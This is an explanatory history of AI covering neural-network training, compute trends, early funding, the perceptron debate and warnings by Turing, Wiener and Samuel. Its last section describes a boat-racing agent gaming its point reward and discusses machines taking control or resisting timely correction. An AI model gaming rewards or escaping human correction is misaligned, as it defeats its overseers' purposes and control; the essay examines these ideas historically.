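# How advanced AI came about: the research, money and public events behind today's systems

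## How today's AI systems learn and what that requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. Four American researchers used the name in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The best-known AI systems of late 2026 are large language models, among them OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. They write text one small piece at a time, and people also use them to write software, search the web and operate other programs.

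Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, combines results from many tests of such models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, the highest so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at 169. They also report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline experiment, at about $1,000 each. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work, none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

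The causes of the field's progress from the Dartmouth proposal to these systems are debatable. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or a result of larger budgets, and doubt that test scores can settle the question. The same doubt applies to the earlier decades. Progress may have come from deliberate choices by researchers and their funders, from accidents, or from increasingly cheap hardware that would have brought the same results whoever was in charge.

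### Written rules and learned parameters

Many of the choices in this history were between two ways of building an intelligent program. In one, symbolic AI, people write knowledge and reasoning into the program as explicit symbols and rules. Chess programs worked this way for decades. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces their design to a 1952 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. In this design, one part of the program looks ahead through possible moves, and another scores each resulting position. Programmers put their knowledge of chess into the scoring, for instance by making a queen worth more than a rook. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same basic structure.

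People can read and correct a written rule, but somebody has to think of it first, and people cannot state the rules behind many things they find easy, such as recognising a face. In the other approach, programmers build a neural network instead of writing rules. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes those numbers until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

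The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, were AI specialists, and that all four favoured symbolic methods, the first approach. Some evidence supported their preference. Plaat, who wrote game-playing programs, recalls that researchers widely thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games, and that many students had confirmed this in their master's theses. That view changed in 2013, when graphics chips (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, had become fast enough for a simple neural network to learn to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

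### How a language model learns

Each unit in a neural network takes in some numbers and multiplies each by an adjustable number called a parameter, or weight. It then adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The output goes to the units in the next layer. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Parameters start out as random numbers, so an untrained network produces nonsense.

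Training corrects the parameters in very small steps. The training program feeds an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and expresses the mismatch as one number, the loss. A method called backpropagation then goes back through the layers and works out a slope for every parameter, which is how much the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Each parameter then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

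new value = old value − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.001 and a slope of 2, the parameter goes down by 0.002. The procedure repeats this for every parameter, over a great many examples. No engineer picks the final values, and the finished file is a very long list of numbers.

A language model's training examples come from ordinary text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The right answer is the token that does come next, so nobody has to label anything. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain the loss. The model receives the first three words, and the training program takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69,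 a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Researchers track the average over all tokens, which is called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. To write, the finished model chooses a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

*Intuitions on language models* (Wei, 2024), a talk by a researcher then at OpenAI, offers an explanation of how practice at guessing words can teach a model useful things. Its example is the unfinished sentence "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to". "Drink" and "study" are likely next words, while "aardvark" and "zucchini" are not, and a model can only tell them apart if it has learned some grammar and something about students. Other sentences depend on arithmetic, a foreign language or the plot of a novel. Wei therefore regards next-word prediction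 on large data as learning a huge number of tasks at once. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that most of the seemingly special techniques in modern AI harness what comes out of training a predictor on a very large body of text.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. More recently, developers have added problems with checkable results, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, software marks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring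 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, among other things, during the reinforcement learning stage.

OpenAI's own figures give some idea of how much this later training contributes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. The latter was an early reasoning model, meaning it was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. From the same data, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, except for one larger model, GPT-4.5.

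Since then, progress in pretraining itself seems to have sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's results and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall of 0.156 means the model gives the correct token about 17% more probability, on a geometric average. However, the test text came from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code could improve on it without improving as much at other things. Mowshowitz also reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI has conceded that the sample of test text was small.

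### Methods, data and compute

Building such a model takes methods, data and compute, and different people supply each. The methods are network designs and training procedures, which came mostly from universities at first and later from company laboratories as well. The data comes from people who wrote web pages, books and computer code, nearly always for other purposes, and from people developers pay to judge answers or write problems.

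Compute, the amount of calculation, often comes from chips that the model's developer doesn't own. Epoch AI estimates that five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mainly rent. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world total at that time. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

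Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* describes two main ways to estimate the total when a developer does not publish it. One is to count the operations the design requires. A network like GPT-3 needs about six operations per parameter for every token of training text. With 175 billion parameters and roughly 300 billion tokens, the total is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 followed by 23 zeros. The other is to multiply the speed of the hardware by the time it ran. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each capable of about 1.6 trillion operations a second. If the cards ran at a third of that speed, the total was about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

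The table adds Epoch AI's figures for the perceptron, an early neural network that the US Navy helped fund, and for Grok 4, whose training run is the largest Epoch knows of.

| System | Year | Operations used in training | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957 | 690,000 | |
| AlexNet | 2012 | about 5 × 10¹⁷ | about 700 billion times |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | about 3 × 10²³ | about 600,000 times |
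| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1,600 times |

These numbers are rough. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch's most certain estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction, its less certain ones by a factor of ten, and its speculative ones by a factor of 31. Even the widest margin is small compared with the smallest step in the table.

Cheaper hardware explains the first step much better than the last. In 2012, two consumer graphics cards did in a week what no budget could have bought in 1957, and those cards existed because people wanted better-looking video games. Since 2020, higher spending has contributed more than cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. This implies that the compute a dollar buys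 has grown about 1.4-fold a year, close to the 1.49 that Epoch measures for AI chips since 2023. At constant spending, five years of that improvement would have multiplied training compute by about six, whereas the actual trend multiplied it by about 3,000. The rest came from increased spending, although spending might not have increased as it did if each dollar had bought no more than before.

The amount of compute is also a poor guide to which model is best. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. 机器之心 reported the news in Chinese in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That figure is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, which is a year older. A reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread,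 points out that "most" means Anthropic's very strongest models may have used more. Even so, better methods must account for a good part of the recent gains.

Totals of this kind cannot show whether a decision or a trend was responsible in any single case. That requires knowing what other people could have done at the time. If cheap hardware was enough, several groups should have reached the same result soon after the equipment became affordable. If a decision mattered, some others with similar equipment and knowledge should have passed up the chance.

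### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence of that sort comes from archived grant proposals, correspondence and official reports, which were written before anyone knew how things would turn out but have biases of their own. Early AI had few commercial products, and Haigh observes in a Communications of the ACM column that its researchers depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. A proposal from those years is therefore better evidence of what its writers promised than of what they believed.

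Memoirs describe motives and quarrels that don't appear in any files. Haigh's main complaint is that they come disproportionately from a few elite laboratories. The funding cuts of the 1970s hit those laboratories hardest, and their members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the recollections, so the decade is remembered as a collapse. Yet membership of the field's main professional group in the United States almost tripled between 1973 and 1978.

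Books on the recent companies, whether by insiders or by journalists with access to them, rely on many people who still hold shares, want a job or bear a grudge, and a scene in a private meeting may rest on one person's memory. Court exhibits are a useful check. From 2024 to 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public emails and messages that the company's founders had sent each other without expecting strangers to read them. But lawyers chose them to win a case, so an email that helped neither side could easily remain private.

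The newest systems are hard to study because companies withhold information about them. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its test scores. That is reasonable for a rough census, but the estimate cannot then be used as evidence that compute produced the scores. Kaplan acknowledges that laboratories rarely share data on pretraining loss, and both Kaplan and Pachocki published theirs as part of an argument about how the industry should limit itself. Outsiders who are given access face restrictions. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative because it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions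 and list what was missing, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind those conclusions.

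## The Dartmouth workshop, the perceptron and military funding, 1955–1970

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) was an application for money for ten men to work together for two months the following summer. John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, wrote it with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. They started from the conjecture that people could describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. They hoped to get machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these.

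The conjecture did not specify how such a machine would work. "Neuron nets" were one of the seven topics on the list, and both Minsky and Rochester had worked on them. The four thought that the computers of the day might be too slow and small to match the brain, but that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. If they were right, paying a few clever people to work for a summer would help more than buying a bigger computer.

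McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 and got $7,500, enough for five weeks, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who directed the foundation's natural sciences programme, gave the idea only restrained support and left the decision to Robert Morison, the director of biological and medical research. Morison wrote to McCarthy in November 1955 that the new field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly" and justified no more than "a modest gamble". McCarthy was far more confident and hoped to have a model of a thinking machine nearly ready to program by the time the workshop began, according to Hertog, who quotes him in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine.

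Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* reconstructs the summer from participants' notes. The workshop ran for about eight weeks, but only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Three to eight people came on a normal day, and some visitors left within hours. McCarthy had wanted the whole group there all summer, and later blamed the short visits on the small grant and people's other commitments. In August he asked the others about a joint project on chess. Minsky strongly opposed it and wanted to work on geometry, several others agreed without much enthusiasm, and the project never happened.

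The workshop helped move the field towards symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic by rearranging symbols, using rules of thumb to guide the search. Minsky, who had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks, turned to symbols around this time. He credited Ray Solomonoff, whose scheme for learning with symbols, he wrote, had "completely replaced my older approach".

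### ARPA's computing office

The Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist through its think tank, the RAND Corporation, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). A tiny amount of military money also supported the group that McCarthy and Minsky started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957. Under a verbal agreement, the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and they helped supervise six graduate students in return.

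IBM could have taken over from there, since it had the computers, had sent staff to Dartmouth and had later welcomed McCarthy to its laboratories. But in about 1960 an internal report recommended firmly against broad support for AI, and the company kept up little beyond some work on chess and checkers.

The US Defense Department set up its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, in response to the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite. In 1962 ARPA opened a computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. He argued that AI was a key to better command-and-control systems, and he interpreted AI broadly enough to include theorem proving, language and graphics. At MIT, the ARPA-funded Project MAC, whose main purpose was to let many people share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. That was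 some $770,000 a year, a hundred times the Rockefeller grant, and it came with few specific objectives. Newell recalled that support of this kind "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

Most of the money went to a few institutions. MIT and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Newell and Simon worked, were the first academic centres, and Stanford became the third after McCarthy moved there in 1963. Carnegie initially received much less than the other two, according to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM. ARPA chose well-connected groups without formal competitive review. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined the agency, and he later went back to run Project MAC. The sociologist James Fleck estimated that ARPA provided about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964 (quoted in Olazaran, 1991, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*).

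These sums were small for the Pentagon. Haigh points out that military agencies supplied roughly 80% of all federal research and development money in the 1950s, and that air defence computers cost far more than AI ever did. But AI depended heavily on the choices of a few officials, because IBM had already declined to fund it and no other sponsor was offering comparable amounts.

In a 1958 paper, Simon and Newell, two of the field's leaders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. According to Haigh, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". Simon and Newell had working programs, but these handled puzzles with exact rules, and nobody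 knew whether the same methods would work on problems without such rules.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, wanted a machine that would learn from examples. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) funded him. His group's Mark 1 perceptron, which Olazaran describes in detail, filled a room. Its artificial retina was a grid of 400 light sensors. Fixed wires, connected largely at random, led from the sensors to 512 "association units", each of which switched on when its sensors gave it a strong enough signal. The association units fed eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only the connections into the response units could change. Each connection had a weight, set by an electrical control that a small motor turned up or down.

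Like the units in today's networks, a response unit adds up its weighted inputs. It then compares the total with a threshold, θ:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ θ, and otherwise 0

Here the x's are the inputs, which are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and the w's are the weights. After each example, the learning rule compares the output with the right answer, or target:

new weight = old weight + step size × (target − output) × input

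If the answer was right, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. If the unit stayed off when it should have switched on, the rule raises the weights of the inputs that were on, and if it switched on wrongly, the rule lowers them. Weights on inputs that were off don't change. The threshold moves one step in the opposite direction to the weights, so a unit that switches on too easily becomes harder to trigger.

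The logical function AND is a convenient test. A unit with two inputs should output 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. In this example, both weights start at 1, the threshold starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.5. The unit therefore switches on if either input is on, which is wrong for AND.

| Inputs | Target | Total | Threshold | Output | w₁, w₂, θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1, 0.5 |
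| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 (wrong) | 1, 0.5, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 (wrong) | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 1, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1, 0.5, 1.5 |

The first three corrections overshoot a little, and the fourth is enough. On a third pass the totals are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Only the last reaches the threshold of 1.5, so the unit now computes AND without anyone having had to work out the weights.

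Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every example, and every example keeps coming back, the rule finds a working setting after a finite number of corrections, wherever the weights start. This result, the perceptron convergence theorem, drew many people into the subject. Minsky later admitted that he had not believed it at first. The theorem does not guarantee that a working setting exists, and much of the later argument was about whether one does.

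The public heard about the perceptron before the Mark 1 existed. In July 1958 ONR and Rosenblatt held a press event in Washington, where they simulated the design on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM computer. The simulation correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

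The demonstration was much more modest than that. A simple perceptron sorts images by how much they overlap on its sensors, not by their shape. It could tell left from right because squares on the same side tended to cover the same sensors, but it could not recognise a square on the left and a square on the right as the same shape. Rosenblatt conceded this in print. He also complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", although he wrote in 1959 that the machine was "capable of having original ideas". Marshall Yovits, who managed the grant at ONR, told Olazaran that the Navy had welcomed the coverage because a government agency needs public support.

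### What a single unit cannot compute

The simplest function that defeats a perceptron's response unit is exclusive-or, or XOR. Its output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 when both are on or both are off. For a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ, the four cases give four conditions:

1. Both inputs off, output 0: 0 < θ
2. Only the first on, output 1: w₁ ≥ θ
3. Only the second on, output 1: w₂ ≥ θ
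4. Both on, output 0: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Because θ is positive, 2θ is larger than θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be larger than θ, but the fourth condition requires it to be smaller. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find any.

Adding one intermediate unit solves the problem. This unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. With weights of 1 on the direct connections and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit receives a total of 1 when one input is on and 0 when both are on, so the network computes XOR. Researchers knew this by 1961, when J.K. Hawkins used XOR in a review to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and noted that networks with several layers could in theory compute any logical function. However, he could not offer a general way to train the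 intermediate units.

Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who came to MIT in 1963, spent several years proving theorems about such limits. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* deals with machines of Rosenblatt's type, which have a fixed layer of association units between the image and the one adjustable layer. The XOR proof doesn't rule out such a machine, because an association unit wired to both inputs could serve as the intermediate unit. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many points of the image a single association unit would need to be connected to. If that number grew with the size of the image, they argued, the machine was no longer combining simple local evidence and had lost its main attraction.

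Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can decide whether the number of black points in an image is odd or even, a problem called parity, only if at least one association unit is connected to every point. XOR is the two-point case of parity. To decide whether a figure is all in one piece, a problem called connectedness, some units need a number of connections that also grows without limit as the image gets larger. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some units would need connections to many hundreds of points.

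A simplified version of their argument about connectedness has the same structure as the XOR proof. It starts with a long figure in two pieces and association units that each cover too small an area to include both ends. A change at either end alone joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. For the machine to output "connected" after either change alone, each change must raise the total from below the threshold to at least the threshold. Because no unit covers both ends, the two increases add together when both changes are made, so the total is higher still and the machine wrongly outputs "connected". An ordinary computer program can solve the problem by starting at one black point, marking every black point that touches it, continuing outwards until it finds no more, and then checking whether any black points are left unmarked.

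These theorems are correct, but they cover only machines with a single adjustable layer. For networks with several adjustable layers, Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem, and that somebody might still discover a powerful learning theorem for such networks.

David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd, and the cover of *Perceptrons* showed two spirals, one connected and one not, that readers could hardly tell apart by eye. Block thought failing at parity was therefore no flaw in a model of human perception. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the single-layer machine as the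 finished design, when Rosenblatt's group regarded it as a first step. Both are fair points about what the theorems imply, but Block could not point to a training method for the larger networks he preferred. He wrote only that they might prove rich "once the mathematical tools become available".

### Did the book end neural network research?

In the usual account, *Perceptrons* proved that neural networks were hopeless, and funders dropped them for more than a decade. Papert, who co-wrote the book, disliked his role in this account. In *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert website, he describes it as a romantic story with "fairytale resonances".

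Two of the three main American neural network projects of the early 1960s had ended before the book appeared, which doesn't fit the usual account. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff at Stanford University published a learning rule similar to Rosenblatt's. By about 1966 Widrow had moved on to antennas that learn to filter out interference, and engineers at Bell Laboratories were soon using related methods to improve telephone lines. At about the same time, the group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran out of money for its learning machine, Minos. The group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them symbolic programming and won ARPA funding for a mobile robot, Shakey.

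Minsky influenced neural network research before the 1969 book. He and Rosenblatt, who had gone to school together in the Bronx, argued so fiercely at conferences around 1960 that colleagues remembered it as a spectator sport. In a 1961 survey of AI, Minsky wrote that randomly wired perceptrons could probably never learn to recognise figures with two separate parts. He also consulted for SRI a couple of times, and Charles Rosen, who led the work there, told Olazaran that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Concern about funding was part of the motive. Minsky said in his own interview that neural network researchers had been trying to get money for bigger machines that didn't seem to be going anywhere. Papert acknowledged in 1988 that the book's hostility came partly from a belief that money and effort were being wasted. Olazaran concludes that many of the book's arguments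 had an important effect on neural network research by the mid-1960s, and the researchers he interviewed confirmed this.

Some writers instead blame Rosenblatt for promising too much, but symbolic AI got money despite exaggerated promises. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, though Minsky denied saying it. Rosen thought much of the article was rubbish, but was pleased that it had brought his group a lot of attention.

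The difference in funding was large. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR through the 1960s, said its grants were $40,000 to $50,000, whereas ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out, and thought the reason was that he offered no big practical benefit. Rosenblatt had also been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance, which can't have helped him with military sponsors. ARPA's money also bought its favoured laboratories good access to computers. The SRI group had no access to a computer for simulating its networks until 1964, very late in the project.

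But more money might not have been enough. The researchers Olazaran interviewed in 1989 repeatedly said that they had been unable to train more than one layer. The perceptron rule requires a correct output for each unit, and nobody knows in advance what an intermediate unit should output. They also could not easily work out how much each weight had contributed to an error, because a threshold unit is either off or on, and a tiny change in a weight usually makes no difference to the output. Backpropagation, which eventually solved the problem, needs units whose output changes gradually. Widrow's group tried various procedures, some of which worked on small networks, but found no general rule. "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded," Widrow said, and he gave this as the main reason he stopped. Rosen called it the most critical problem his group faced.

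Hardware was probably a secondary obstacle. The Mark 1 used a motor for every weight, so a version with thousands of weights would have been impractically large, and Yovits believed a bigger machine would have been pointless with the components of the time. But the smallest network that computes XOR has two threshold units, and Widrow tested a two-layer system with only four. Researchers got stuck even on networks they could build. Cheaper computers would not have supplied a training method, though they would have let more people look for one, and for longer.

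In a later article in Social Studies of Science, Olazaran argues that the official verdict, that neural networks had to be abandoned, owed more to symbolic AI's rise as an institution and its need for legitimacy than to technical results. Olazaran holds that the evidence at the time was open to other readings. This explains convincingly how an intuitive judgement about networks with several layers came to be treated as a proof. It explains less well why Widrow and the SRI group gave up, since their own testimony points to a technical failure. They gave that testimony after backpropagation had become famous, and may have exaggerated how much they had felt the need for such a method. But Nils Nilsson of SRI had already written in a 1965 book that no efficient procedure existed for training all the layers of a network together.

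Rosenblatt continued his work, and in his last years he was building a machine that was supposed to see, hear and speak. He called it Tobermory, after the talking cat in a story by Saki. Richard O'Brien, the head of his division at Cornell University, said that Rosenblatt had once had hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants, but that the money "melted like summer snow". Denicoff's account suggests a smaller figure. O'Brien blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that military research money must serve a direct military need. Rosenblatt drowned in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday. Block's review remained his side's main published answer to *Perceptrons*.

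## Warnings from the first generation of researchers, 1950–1976

While Minsky and Rosenblatt argued about which kind of machine to build, a few of their contemporaries asked what would happen if either kind worked. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good thought people might lose control of machines that were faster or cleverer than themselves. Joseph Weizenbaum, writing in 1976, was more worried about machines that did as they were told. A perfectly obedient machine would have answered the others' fears, but governments could still use it to spy on people, and doctors or managers could still hand it decisions that a person ought to make.

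### Turing's radio talk

Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* in about 1951 for The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. Each week a guest gave a talk and a panel discussed it. Two of the regular panellists, the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton, had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon overtake people. He concluded that sooner or later people must "expect the machines to take control", and compared this to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, in which a people have destroyed their machines for fear of being ruled by them. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places Turing's passage near the start of a timeline of such arguments.

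Turing did not explain how greater intelligence would turn into control, which is the weakest step in his argument. He also did not call for any action. He died in 1954, and there is no sign that the talk affected anyone's research plans. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal included self-improving machines among its aims but did not discuss how to control them.

### Wiener's argument about speed and purpose

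Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He gave his warning in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and the journal Science published it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

Wiener first attacked a common assumption, that a machine can only give back what its makers put in and must therefore stay under their control. His counterexample was a checkers program at IBM. Like the early chess programs, a simple checkers program plays by a fixed scoring formula, such as:

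score = w₁ × (lead in pieces) + w₂ × (mobility) + …

Between games, a learning program also analyzes the record of earlier ones to find which weights correlate best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the IBM program could beat its programmer. He had chosen the factors in the formula, but the program had set their weights, and its tactics could surprise him.

Wiener accepted that people could probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but he thought that might be too late. To correct a machine, somebody has to notice that it is going wrong, work out what to do and do it before the machine causes irreversible harm. An off switch doesn't help much if nobody knows when to press it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles are sound but the patient cannot stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs.

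A delay of this kind does no harm if the machine is doing what its owner wants, so Wiener's argument also depends on how well people state their purposes. He imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that controls nuclear weapons would have to learn from war games, since enough experience of real nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice "national survival". Wiener wrote that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

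Wiener also worried about intelligence itself. Masters want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but he thought nobody could be completely both. He suggested that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master. This is close to Turing's point, and Wiener supported it with little more than the analogy. His bottle factory example is stronger because it doesn't require a machine cleverer than its owner.

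### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had lost to the checkers program, replied in Science that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces his main premises. The first is that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Later systems don't work by magic either, and people still disagree about whether any machine could have a will, but Wiener's argument doesn't require one. He used stories about genies and magic wishes because the magic in them carries out requests literally, and a bottle factory can carry out its instructions just as literally without having a will.

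Samuel's second premise is that, except when a machine malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". If this means that the output follows from the program and the data, it is true of today's neural networks, but it does not answer Wiener's complaint that people fail to foresee what follows. If it means that the programmers knowingly put in whatever comes out, it is false. Nobody chooses the values of the billions of parameters in a language model, and Samuel did not choose the weights in the checkers program that beat him.

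The third premise is that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. Later systems fit this premise fairly well, but in a way that supports Wiener. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. They wanted it to race, but the rule they had set led it to go round in circles hitting the same few targets, and it never finished the race.

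Samuel's fourth premise, that a machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed, has held up worst. Language models learn to translate and do arithmetic without anyone writing instructions for either task.

He concluded that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. His own program was a third possibility, because it was an ordinary mechanism and he still could not predict what it would do.

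Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for social scientists, Samuel (1962) wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called his fears largely unjustified. He also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, partly because he underestimated how far they would improve. That is a fair criticism of the 1952 paper, but it makes Wiener's later alarm look more reasonable. Computers in 1981 mostly stored and processed information, as Samuel noted, and the automatic factory was still not fully realised, so the conditions Wiener had warned about had hardly been tested.

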